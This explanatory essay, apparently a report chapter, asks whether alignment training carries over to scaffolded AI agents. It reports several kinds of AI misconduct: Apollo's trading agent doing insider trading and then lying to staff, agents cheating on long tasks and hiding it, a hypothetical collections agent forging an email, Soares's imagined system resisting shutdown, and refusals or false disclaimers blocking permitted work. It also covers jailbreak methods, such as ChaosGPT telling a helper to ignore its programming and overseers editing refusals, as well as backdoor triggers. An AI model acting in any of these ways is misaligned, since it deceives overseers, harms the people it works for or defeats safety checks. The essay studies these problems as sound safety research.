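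The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a rough consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens what the base model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. Most of these results fit that consensus.

The dispute matters less than it first appears to for elicitation in the narrow sense, because a prompt can draw out an ability regardless of which stage of training put it into the weights. The results on combining skills matter more, because a scaffold can combine them itself. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studied harnesses that split a long task into model calls, each of which looks familiar on its own. After training on short tasks, the recursive harness coped with versions 2 to 64 times longer, while the model without a harness improved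 less. On a task where the researchers could check individual calls, the calls were about as accurate in the new versions as in training.

That experiment included further training, so it isn't pure elicitation, but it shows how a harness can combine familiar tasks into an unfamiliar one. For the collections agent, the familiar tasks might be summarising the clerk's message, listing ways to get paid sooner and drafting a short email in the finance director's style. The model could already do each of these, and alignment training could reasonably have treated each as harmless but may never have dealt with the three together.

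### How deep alignment training goes

The superficial alignment hypothesis is about skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety. Whether trained values are also superficial is a separate question. The best-known evidence that they can be comes from research on refusals.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) observed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusals nearly always open the same way. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then had base models, which had no safety training, continue a response that already began "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced the share of harmful outputs from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model can therefore look safe in tests even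 if training changes little more than its first few words.

To test whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers fed harmful answers to a chat model and its base model and compared the probabilities the two models assigned to each next token. The probabilities differed a lot for the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

Their explanation is that training rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not naturally begin a harmful one and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for its own outputs, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training has almost nothing there to correct.

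If alignment training generally works this way, it weakens the shared-weights argument. Halfway through its task, the collections agent has no harmful request to refuse. Its behavior after the point where a refusal would usually appear might then be much as pretraining and skill training left it. But the measurements cover only small models from 2023 and 2024, and only their refusal of harmful requests. Training for honesty, for example, may affect more of a model's behavior. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for the claim.

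Alignment training can also affect more than the first few tokens of a response. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal, the effect reached later tokens. ShallowDefend trains a model to assess the request before deciding how to respond, which spreads the effect over the whole assessment.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examines a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a text as harmful. The signal was weak at the words the model was generating and strong at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Inserting that marker partway through a harmful answer made the signal easy to read, and it was clearer the further the answer had gone. The weights could therefore support this recognition at any point, but it was mostly inactive during ordinary generation. An agent scaffold that starts a new assistant turn after every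 tool result may unintentionally reactivate it each time.

### A character behind every task

The shared-weights argument is strongest if alignment training gives the model a general character rather than only teaching it to refuse particular requests. A character that shapes how the model answers questions about medicine, money and software would probably also shape how it handles an email inbox. This is presumably part of the appeal of training a model on a written constitution.

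The best support for this idea comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which researchers fine-tune a model on bad advice about one narrow topic and it becomes malicious on unrelated topics as well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. The feature that most strongly pushed the original model towards misalignment responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. The researchers called it a "toxic persona" because it seemed to represent a whole character rather than a single trait.

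In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described an "assistant persona" feature whose activity fell more than any other feature's after models were trained on bad advice. When the researchers turned it back up, misalignment fell below 1% in all their misaligned models, and the answers stayed coherent.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, using questions from only one field, such as health or car maintenance. The models also showed these traits in other fields, though the evil trait was weaker than the other two. The evil models' scores on a broad knowledge test hardly changed, so the training had altered how they behaved without making them less able.

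If good traits spread as readily as bad ones, these results come close to supporting the shared-weights argument. But most of these experiments installed bad traits, and the models answered questions instead of carrying out tasks with tools.

A model can also have a character that its behavior doesn't show. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 bad examples with a trigger phrase and 500 good ones without it. The bad character then hardly showed until the phrase appeared. The researchers planted this trigger, but similar triggers also arise by accident.

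*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applied the few-parameter method to behaviour. An earlier large search had found prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of each behaviour, updating only a random 5% of a small set of added parameters. They then divided the resulting score by the score from updating all the added parameters. The ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

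So dispositions, like skills, can be easy to elicit even if they don't appear in ordinary use. The method also distinguished models with a deliberately hidden habit from similar models without it, after ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to do so. The researchers haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. Even so, their results are a reason to doubt that the character a model shows in chat is the only one its weights contain.

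### Skills that were never active

The most serious objection is that a skill can be in a model's weights even if the alignment data never exercised it. Training adjusts a model according to what it computes on the training examples, so examples that don't use a skill have little direct effect on how the model uses it.

Reinforcement learning can encourage or discourage only what a model does during training. Qi and colleagues' account of refusals is a small, documented case of this limit, because training could not correct harmful continuations that the model no longer produced. Greenblatt and colleagues found the same limit when they tried to unlock mathematics by reinforcement learning, which worked poorly if the locked model almost never reached a right answer to reward. Reinforcement learning therefore can't directly shape a skill that stays unused until someone builds the right scaffold.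 This is one way to get mismatched generalization, where a model is competent in a domain that its safety training never reached.

Defenders of the shared-weights argument can reasonably reply that alignment training would not need to cover every skill if the disposition depends on features that are active during every task. The assistant persona is a plausible candidate. In chat, it is most active at the marker that opens each assistant message, and many scaffolds use the same marker before every tool call.

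But OpenAI found that this feature responds most strongly to instructional, explanatory writing, and that turning it up makes answers clearer, more neutral and more practical. These traits fit a character who gives advice. The feature may be just as active when the model fills in the sender's name on an email, or it may weaken when the output isn't an answer to anyone. Researchers could measure this by comparing the feature's activity in chat and during tool calls, then turning it down to see whether the agent behaves worse.

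## Whether abilities generalize further than trained values

Some researchers expect a model's abilities to carry over to situations where its trained values do not. They think this is the normal result of training, not an occasional gap in the data. In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, claimed that capabilities generalize further than alignment. A model generalizes when it keeps doing in unfamiliar situations what it learned to do in training. If Soares is right, the shared-weights argument fails in a predictable way, and the more capable a scaffold makes a model, the less we can infer about its conduct from its alignment training. Other researchers argue that values generalize more easily than abilities.

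### Soares's claim

Soares expected some developer's future AI system to generalize so well that it could master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, mostly without training on its most impressive feats. He called this the "sharp left turn" and predicted that the system's alignment would fail when it happened.

He illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. It teaches them to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, to leave the landscape of Minecraft mostly intact and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes far more capable. It still avoids wishful thinking, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs help with almost any task, but it is no longer willing to let people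 shut it down, because a shutdown would get in the way of almost any goal.

Soares's reason is that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. He compares this to a well that systems slide into. But he argues that accurate thinking is equally useful for any goal, and that no equally strong pull draws a system towards the goals its developers intended. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and this gave humans appetites for food and sex. When humans later understood reproduction, they invented condoms rather than making it their aim to have as many descendants as possible.

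People who share this view often also argue that false beliefs and bad plans get corrected without anyone arranging it, because false beliefs produce wrong predictions and bad plans fail. A value that differs from the one the developers wanted produces no such error.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from the company Goodfire AI, argues that general ability improves a model's score in almost any training environment, including a botched one. If engineers meant to teach a model weather records and loaded Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would still know more than before. Good values, however, can lower a model's score when the training is flawed. If human raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, a sincere model scores worse than a flattering one, so training favours flattery.

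Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, which helps their skills generalize. This tendency does not help much with values, because the simplest rule that fits flawed feedback reproduces the flaw. On this account, a model could generalize extremely well and still be misaligned because it learned exactly what the raters rewarded.

The essay then considers which flaws a capable model can fix for itself. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with a 2. When it applies the rule in an engineering task, its numbers are inconsistent or its code models a bridge badly, so it can trace the mistake. Now suppose its training in niceness also left it with a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but whether it resists depends on its other values, and it can't learn which of those to keep from a failed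 calculation.

This argument about self-correction applies directly to scaffolds because it does not require changing the weights. A scaffold returns error messages, test results and replies, which the model can use to correct its work within a single run. The collections agent learns from a bounced email that it had the wrong address, but if it forges an email from the finance director and the clerk pays, the only feedback is the payment, which does not show the agent that the forgery was wrong.

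If the claim holds for a model made more able by scaffolding alone, the model's skill at finishing the task should carry over to the new scaffold better than its restraint about how to finish it. This prediction goes beyond what Soares wrote, because his own claim applies only once abilities generalize very far, and a better prompt or a modest new tool may never take a model that far.

The contrast between skill and values is also not absolute. A scaffold is an artificial environment, so its builder can include a person or a rule that rejects a forged email. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* acknowledges this kind of supervision but notes that somebody has to design it precisely, whereas feedback on skill arises without such design. It also says that a model could want to have the values its trainers intended. Such a model would correct its own values, but training would first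 have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the others.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes behavior that looks like skill without restraint. It reports that on very difficult tasks in long-running agent scaffolds, AIs quite commonly cheat and do not make this clear in their outputs. AIs that continue the same project often fail to flag the earlier cheating, partly because misleading write-ups have convinced them.

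This is one practitioner's experience, though, and the trouble occurs mostly on large tasks that a program cannot easily check. Reinforcement learning may also have taught the models to cheat, in which case the problem is that a bad disposition carried over rather than that a good one failed to carry over.

### Mismatched generalization

Claims about systems much more capable than any that exist are difficult to test. Soares admitted that most of the advance evidence he expected was evidence people had already seen. Mismatched generalization, a term from 2023 work on jailbreaks, is a narrower idea that researchers can test on existing models. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training, so a model is likely to be competent in some domains that its safety training never reached.

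Here too, a disposition counts as failing to carry over only if the same weights reliably show it in the setting where it was trained, do comparable harmless tasks well in the new setting, and show the disposition much less often there.

The 2023 work distinguished this failure from competing objectives, where a model's safety goals conflict with something else it has learned to do, such as following instructions. The collections agent could fail either because nothing in its training connects filling in a sender's name with impersonating somebody, or because it recognises the impersonation but gives more weight to the customer's Friday deadline. To tell these apart, a researcher could describe the same deadline and the same clerk in a chat and ask the model what to do. If it recommends the forged email there too, the scaffold is not the cause.

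Even a clear case of a model's abilities generalizing further than its values would not establish that this happens in general. Values can also generalize further than abilities, as when a model refuses to break into a mail server that it could not have broken into anyway. Few people notice such cases, since the worst result is usually an unnecessary refusal. Experiments that look only for harmful actions will therefore find only cases where abilities generalize further.

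More training in the neglected domain might fix mismatched generalization, which doesn't imply that the model has a rival goal. Soares expects such fixes to fail as the system becomes more capable.

### Pope's list

Pope (2023) gives the best-known reply in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, part of which attacks the evolutionary analogy. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation. Before culture, all of that learning was lost at death. Even if culture preserved only one part in ten thousand, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. On this account, human abilities grew rapidly because culture began to pass on learning that had previously been lost. AI developers do not discard learning in this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump.

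*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to the conclusion that evolution should drop out of the discussion entirely. It argues that the same standard would rule out most historical comparisons, since the mechanism behind them rarely matches AI exactly.

Pope also denies that modern humans are an example of values failing in a new environment. Each brain learns from its own surroundings, so he counts ancient and modern humans as different training runs rather than as one trained system moved to a new environment. This is a reasonable objection to the evolution analogy, but a released model in an unfamiliar scaffold is one trained system in a new environment. Although rejecting the analogy removes one reason to expect the model's values to fail, it gives no reason to expect them to hold.

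His positive case is a list of eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities. He does not expect catastrophic interference between any of the 88 pairs. Chain of thought and tool use, which matter most for scaffolds, are not among the eleven:

| Advance on Pope's list | What it changes | Could it make a released model more able with its weights fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla scaling laws | How developers divide training compute between model size and data | No |
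| *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* | Adds a short extra stage of training | No |
| Better tuning of hyperparameters | Settings for training and architecture | No |
| Retrieval, as in RETRO | Lets the model draw on a database of text | Partly: the text comes from outside the weights, but RETRO also needs a different architecture |
| 1-bit Adam | Compresses what processors send one another during training | No |
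| Several passes over high-quality text | Training data | No |
| A possible improvement on the Adam optimizer | How training adjusts the weights | No |
| Training across many low-memory processors | Hardware used for training | No |
| Stable 8-bit models | Precision of the model's arithmetic | It mainly makes the model cheaper to run |
| Extra normalization inside attention layers | Architecture, to keep training stable | No |
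| The Hyena operator | Replaces attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another | No |

Retrieval is the only item on the list that resembles something a software firm might add after release. The rest are mostly ways developers learned to train models more cheaply and reliably.

The alignment techniques on the list are also mixed. Six shape behavior: RLHF, constitutional AI (in which a model revises its own answers according to written principles), instruction prompt tuning, pretraining with human preferences, supervising a model's reasoning process, and having models write their own instruction data. But model-written evaluations only measure behavior, and the method for discovering latent knowledge only looks for what a model internally treats as true. That method may also fall under an exception Pope makes, since he expects techniques that depend on a model's internal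 structure to transfer poorly to new architectures.

Pope argues that the training technique carries over, so a developer that has worked out RLHF for one kind of model can use it again on the next. Pope expects some difficulty, such as engineers having to find the best RLHF settings again after moving to RETRO. But nobody repeats the alignment training when a software firm puts released weights in a loop, so the collections agent could still forge the email even if Pope is right about all 88 pairs.

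Critics made a related objection soon after Pope published. They said his "capabilities advances" are changes of method, whereas the dispute concerns measured ability. The relevant question would be, for example, whether RLHF still works on a model that becomes able to translate between English and French. One critic granted that the abilities that had emerged so far did not seem to conflict with alignment techniques, but worried about a much larger cluster of future abilities arriving nearly all at once. Another thought the advances on Pope's list were too small to be much evidence about bigger ones.

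A new scaffold avoids this disagreement about terms because it is a change of method that raises measured ability while leaving the weights the same. Pope proposed the right kind of experiment, which is to choose an alignment technique and a capabilities technique at random and measure whether the second makes the first less effective. He called such measurements very important but had not run the experiment.

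He also gives a rule of thumb that applies to scaffolds better than his list does. He argues that training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it more likely to act that way in similar situations. Whether trained behavior carries over would then depend on how similar an inbox with a deadline is to a request in a chat. The model may not represent the two as similar, even if a person would recognize fraud in both.

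### Whether values are easier to learn

AI researcher Beren Millidge goes further than Pope. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. He starts from a conjecture in a paper on RLHF that the reward model, which scores answers in place of human raters, usually generalizes better than the model it helps to train. He notes that a reward model is often a small component added to a much larger language model, and that it works well although nobody puts much effort into training it.

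He gives other arguments for the same conclusion. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and people are much better at criticising outcomes than at producing them. Small children know what they want long before they can get it. A judge who is unsure can assume the worst and do little damage, but an unsure agent still has to find a plan that works. Humans also write about their values constantly, so a language model learns them in pretraining with almost no extra effort.

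If this is right, a model's values could already cover abilities it does not yet have. A person can oppose forging cheques without knowing how to forge one. Similarly, a model that learned to oppose fraud in chat would already oppose email fraud before anyone gave it an email account.

The argument is weakest in its step from judging well to acting well. Soares had already said that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because a system can understand a value without its own aims changing. If asked, the collections agent might say that writing in the director's name is fraud, and then do it. Beren acknowledges that he does not fully understand how to instil values in an agent, and warns that a model that optimises directly against a reward model may find and exploit the reward model's flaws.

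A more practical difficulty with scaffolds is that the reward model is used during training and normally isn't part of the released product. Its good judgment therefore helps the collections agent only to the extent that the released weights learned to act on it. The software firm could add a separate judge to the scaffold, but that would be a new safeguard, not a disposition carried over from training.

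Some of the evidence is also out of date. In 2024 Beren cited the general struggles of AI agents as evidence that acting is much harder than understanding. Agents have improved a great deal since then, as AISI's 14-hour horizon in cybersecurity illustrates.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* offers evidence on whether values learned from text will guide a model's conduct. The model trained on either aligned or misaligned documents during midtraining, a stage after the bulk of pretraining. The choice of documents affected its alignment on tests close to that training, but on more realistic chat and agent tests it scored about the same with either kind.

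OpenAI calls these early negative results, and they come from a single model. They don't show a gap between chat and scaffolds, since the effect faded in both. Bad values also failed to spread, which is somewhat reassuring. But anyone who thinks a model picks up values from text and then acts on them almost automatically has to explain why the aligned documents made so little difference.

### What each side predicts for a fixed model

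The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Optimists tend to assume that an AI is robustly motivated to be honest or helpful, and argue that this motivation would guide it in new situations. Pessimists doubt that training produces such a robust motivation.

Optimists and pessimists also have different systems in mind. The pessimistic case is strongest for an AI that generates ideas, keeps the ones that work and builds on them without human help, as scientists do over generations. Each round opens up options that nobody trained it to handle. A model with fixed weights can accumulate ideas this way only in the text it can read at one time and the notes its scaffold stores. The optimistic case is therefore easier to make for a short run in which a person checks each step than for a long run with memory and little supervision.

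None of these writers made detailed predictions about scaffolds, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments. In each comparison, the weights stay fixed and the model can do harmless versions of the task competently.

| What to measure | If abilities generalize further | If values generalize at least as far |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the same harmful request in chat and with tools | Lower with tools | About the same in both |
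| Use of dishonest shortcuts as the scaffold improves | Rises, because the model finds more shortcuts that work | Stays level or falls, because the model also judges its situation better |
| Response to its own earlier steps | Repairs failed steps and leaves dishonest ones alone | Corrects or reports dishonest steps too |
| Response to doubt about whether an action is allowed | Goes ahead if the action helps the task | Asks, or holds back |
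| Conduct over a long run with stored notes | Gets worse while competence holds | Holds up as long as competence does |
| Answers when somebody asks whether the action is wrong | Correct | Correct |

The last row doesn't distinguish the two views, because under both the model would know what people value. Good behavior in a modest scaffold would not refute Soares, since his claim is about much larger capability gains. He said he might change his mind if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he could not say in advance which thresholds.

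Pope's rule about similar circumstances suggests that good conduct would weaken as the scaffold became less like the situations in training, a more gradual pattern than either column shows. The collections agent might refuse when a customer tells it outright to impersonate the director, hesitate when the customer only hints at it, and forge the email when the idea comes from a clerk's remark in an old message.

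## The autonomous-agent programs of 2023

In spring 2023, people outside the AI companies began turning released chat models into agents on a large scale. Their programs provide some of the earliest evidence on whether alignment training carries over when a model runs inside a scaffold. The evidence is limited, mainly because the agents were so bad at their tasks.

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, lead developer at the company Significant Gravitas, uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, as Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks earlier. By 21 April, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, Auto-GPT had more than 100,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow.

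Weng (2023), in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*, reproduces Auto-GPT's system message, the standing instructions that the model receives. The program works in a loop:

1. **Goal.** The user gives the agent a name, a description and a short list of goals. Auto-GPT inserts them into the system message.
2. **Plan.** The model replies in a fixed format, with fields for its reasoning, a short plan and criticism of that plan.
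3. **Tool call.** The same reply names one of 20 commands. The model can search Google, read a web page, write a file, run Python code, post a tweet or start a helper agent that runs on GPT-3.5.
4. **Result.** Auto-GPT runs the command and collects the output.
5. **Memory.** The system message warns the model that its short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words, so it should save anything important to a file.
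6. **Next step.** Auto-GPT sends the model a new prompt and repeats the process until the model issues the command for a completed task.

Auto-GPT's instructions require the model to make its decisions "without seeking user assistance", which discourages it from checking with the user before a step it is unsure about. They also require it to "pursue simple strategies with no legal complications", so an agent that stayed within the law may have been following this instruction rather than a disposition from alignment training.

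BabyAGI, by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, was simpler. *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications* describes how it kept a list of tasks and used GPT-4 to produce a result for the first task, then write new tasks based on that result, and then reorder the list. A database stored the results for later use.

The original BabyAGI did not act on the text it wrote. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes it as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks". If asked to collect a debt, it could have written a plan that included a forged email, but it had no way to send the email. Other developers soon built versions that acted on the internet.

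### ChaosGPT and the helper that refused

In early April, a user told an Auto-GPT agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, then posted a video of the run. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that the agent searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device. The agent then tried to attract followers on Twitter, where it had posted two tweets and had 19 followers by the time Vice reported on it.

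ChaosGPT also started a GPT-3.5 helper to research weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. This did not work, so ChaosGPT went back to searching on its own.

The helper's refusal is a small example of refusal training carrying over to an agent program. The helper was running inside software that OpenAI had not built and answering another model rather than a person, and it kept refusing when ChaosGPT pushed back. But it received its task as a message, much as it would have in a chat, so the setting was fairly similar to the one in which models usually learn to refuse.

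According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the main agent also ran on GPT-3.5. If that is right, much the same model pursued the destructive goal under one prompt and rejected it under another, possibly because the user had told the main agent to act as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Giving a model a villain's role can also jailbreak it in an ordinary chat, so the agent loop may have made no difference.

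The Decoder also notes that ChaosGPT planned to manipulate people only within the law. This restriction probably came from the line about legal complications in Auto-GPT's system message.

Weng summarises a more systematic test of the 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots. Researchers asked it to synthesise known chemical weapons, and it accepted 4 of 11 requests. Of the seven rejections, two came in response to the prompt alone and five came after a web search. In those five cases, the search may have helped the model's alignment training take effect, perhaps by identifying some compounds that the model had not recognised. Accepting 4 of 11 requests is still a poor record, but without a test of the same requests in a chat, it is hard to say how much of it the agent setting explains.

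### The ARC Evals study

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at ARC Evals (now METR) studied much the same kind of agent under supervision. They wanted to know how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to acquire resources, copy themselves to new machines and cope with new obstacles.

The researchers built four agents by combining three scaffolds with two versions of GPT-4 and one version of Anthropic's Claude. They gave each agent 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to fine-tuning another language model, for 48 runs in total. A person watched each run and checked actions that could affect the outside world.

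The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, all on four of the easier tasks. All four agents found the password. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read BBC articles.

The failures were often basic. Agents repeated the same failing command, invented employees' names and email addresses, or blamed their login details when the fault was in their own code. One agent's task was to make sure its scaffold always restarted after a crash. It wrote a command that would have shut the scaffold down if the command had run on the same machine as the scaffold.

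One of the hardest tasks was to obtain a student's university password by phishing. The student had consented, and the researchers intercepted any email. One GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name, drafted an invitation based on that person's interests, made an unconvincing copy of the login page and got stuck in a loop while signing up for web hosting.

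This agent did no harm because it was incompetent, so the outcome doesn't show whether it was willing to steal the password. The same problem affects most observations of agents in 2023. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that the best GPT-4 agent completed only 10.59% of the tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary work on realistic websites. An agent that usually fails at harmless tasks will usually fail at harmful ones too, whatever its dispositions.

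The agents in the study often refused. In the phishing run, the GPT-4 agent refused ten times, about 6% of its actions, and the Claude agent was particularly prone to refusing. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure ability rather than willingness, so the overseers edited the refusals and let the runs continue.

Those refusals are reasonable evidence that training carried over, at least for requests that openly mentioned something harmful. They also seem fragile, because formulaic edits often got past them. However, editing a model's own words is an attack on its safeguards, so what the agents did afterwards doesn't show that training failed to carry over. We can't tell from these runs whether an agent left alone would have stopped at its first refusal or resumed the task a few steps later.

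Less useful habits also appeared in the scaffold. Agents sometimes insisted that, as language models, they could not create an account or run a command, though the scaffold allowed it. Claude objected to looking up a password the researchers had provided for the task. Such disclaimers would often have been accurate in a plain chat, but they were false in the scaffold and made the agents less capable and, incidentally, less dangerous.

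OpenAI had fine-tuned the released version of GPT-4 to be more helpful and harmless than the earlier version, and the released version completed a few more tasks. So the training that was supposed to make GPT-4 safer may also have made it a better agent.

### ToolEmu

ToolEmu, a 2023 benchmark by Ruan and co-authors, tests whether agents cause harm by accident. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that the users in ToolEmu mean well but leave something important out of their instructions. For example, a user whose disk is nearly full asks the agent to free as much space as possible, and the agent has to infer that it should not delete important files.

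ToolEmu uses a language model to imitate 311 tools, because building real ones would have taken a great deal of work. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) describes the procedure. The agent receives a request and a description of its tools. Each time it calls a tool, a second model writes a plausible result. When the agent declares the task finished, a third model, which has a list of possible risks that the agent never saw, scores the whole run from 0 to 3 for safety and from 0 to 3 for helpfulness.

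The ToolEmu benchmark has 144 cases that use 36 sets of tools and cover nine kinds of risk. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a simulated test takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real test environment. But simulation also produces false alarms, and human reviewers confirmed that only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were real risks.

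Plaut ran 19 open-weight models on ToolEmu before training them further, and all of them scored poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut takes this as a sign that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agent settings.

That conclusion is plausible but hard to establish with ToolEmu alone. Most of the requests are legitimate, and refusing some of them, such as a request to send firefighters to a burning building, would be dangerous. Safe behavior therefore depends on caution about missing details, which the models may not reliably show in chat either. A chat model that guesses what a user meant usually produces, at worst, an unhelpful answer that the user can correct, but an agent with the same habit may delete the wrong files. If the models also guess in chat, the agent's harmful behavior would be a habit that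 carried over from there.

Lack of skill could also explain the low scores, but only in part, because Plaut's later training on the benchmark made the models much safer.

### A trading agent that hid its reasons

In November 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, presented an experiment in which the AI's incompetence mattered much less. They placed GPT-4 in a simulated investment firm as a trading agent called Alpha. The firm's staff told Alpha about a "surprise merger announcement" at another company, according to Business Insider's *AI bot performed insider trading and lied about its actions, study shows* (2023).

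Inquirer's *AI bots can lie and perform insider trading* reports that the staff told the agent that trading on inside information was against the rules, and the agent agreed that it should comply. After somebody suggested that the firm was struggling financially, the agent bought the shares, on the grounds that "the risk associated with not acting seems to outweigh the insider trading risk". When the staff asked whether it had used inside information, it said it had not.

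The agent's instructions did not tell it to lie. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that the behavior "occurs consistently". The agent also understood the rule well enough to agree with it, so this was not a blunder like the one that ended the phishing run. Of the 2023 experiments, this one looks most like a case of a model judging a situation correctly and then acting against its own judgement.

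*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the experiment does not show that an aim to deceive originated in the model. GPT-4 may merely have continued the story it was given, in which a trader under pressure receives a tip. The probability of the trade also changed substantially with the wording of the system prompt, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging insider trading.

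This is a good objection to calling GPT-4 a schemer, but it matters less for carry-over, which can fail even if the model has no rival goal. A model that behaves dishonestly whenever its situation resembles a story about dishonesty would be a serious problem for a firm that gives it a brokerage account.

If GPT-4 was role-playing and treated the simulation as fiction, its alignment training may have allowed what it did, because writing dialogue for a crooked trader is normally acceptable in chat.

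### What people expected

In his spring 2023 post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Seth Herd wrote that programs like Auto-GPT might "fan the sparks of AGI in GPT-4 into a fire". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He expected both good and bad agents, and thought preventing hostile ones would ultimately require very strong global monitoring.

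Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was less impressed. He noted in *On AutoGPT* that the program strayed from its task, went in loops and left work half-finished. He found that positive reports mostly concerned things GPT-4 could do on its own.

Mowshowitz was closer to the truth about GPT-4 itself. The ARC Evals and WebArena results show that the loops of 2023 did not turn it into a competent autonomous agent. Herd's broader expectation, that language models in loops would become important agents, has held up much better. The agents in AISI's cybersecurity tests are language models in scaffolds, but the models are newer, so better scaffolds do not explain all of the agents' competence. Developers now also train models for agent work themselves, which gives them a chance to shape how the models behave as agents. They did not have that chance when Auto-GPT appeared on GitHub.

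Kinniment and colleagues did not treat their agents' failures as reassuring. They warned that scaffolds would probably improve rapidly and that their tests could not rule out dangerous agents built on the next generation of models. By March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) was claiming that AI systems could already copy themselves, which is part of what ARC Evals had tried to measure.

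ChaosGPT led some people to worry less about subtle flaws in a model's values and more about its users. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* judged that ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to do serious damage, but pointed out that it takes only one person to ask a more capable system to cause harm. Someone had made such a request within about a week of Auto-GPT's release, so there was little doubt that such a person existed. It was unclear whether the more capable model would refuse, and the peaceable response of one GPT-3.5 helper was weak evidence that it would.

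The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were more optimistic in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. They argued that the behavior of such agents is easier to predict because they pursue goals written in ordinary language and store them in a form people can read. The trading experiment partly supports this argument, because the agent stated its reason for the trade in plain English. But the agent gave staff a false answer, and its readable reasoning would not have helped a manager who relied on that answer.

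## Whether a refusal learned in chat also stops a tool call

The agent experiments of 2023 rarely tested the same requests in plain chat, so nobody could tell how much of the bad behavior came from the scaffold. Some developers' safety reports still lack this comparison. AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a model tools and openly malicious tasks such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm without jailbreaks, compared with 0% on several thousand harmful chat requests.

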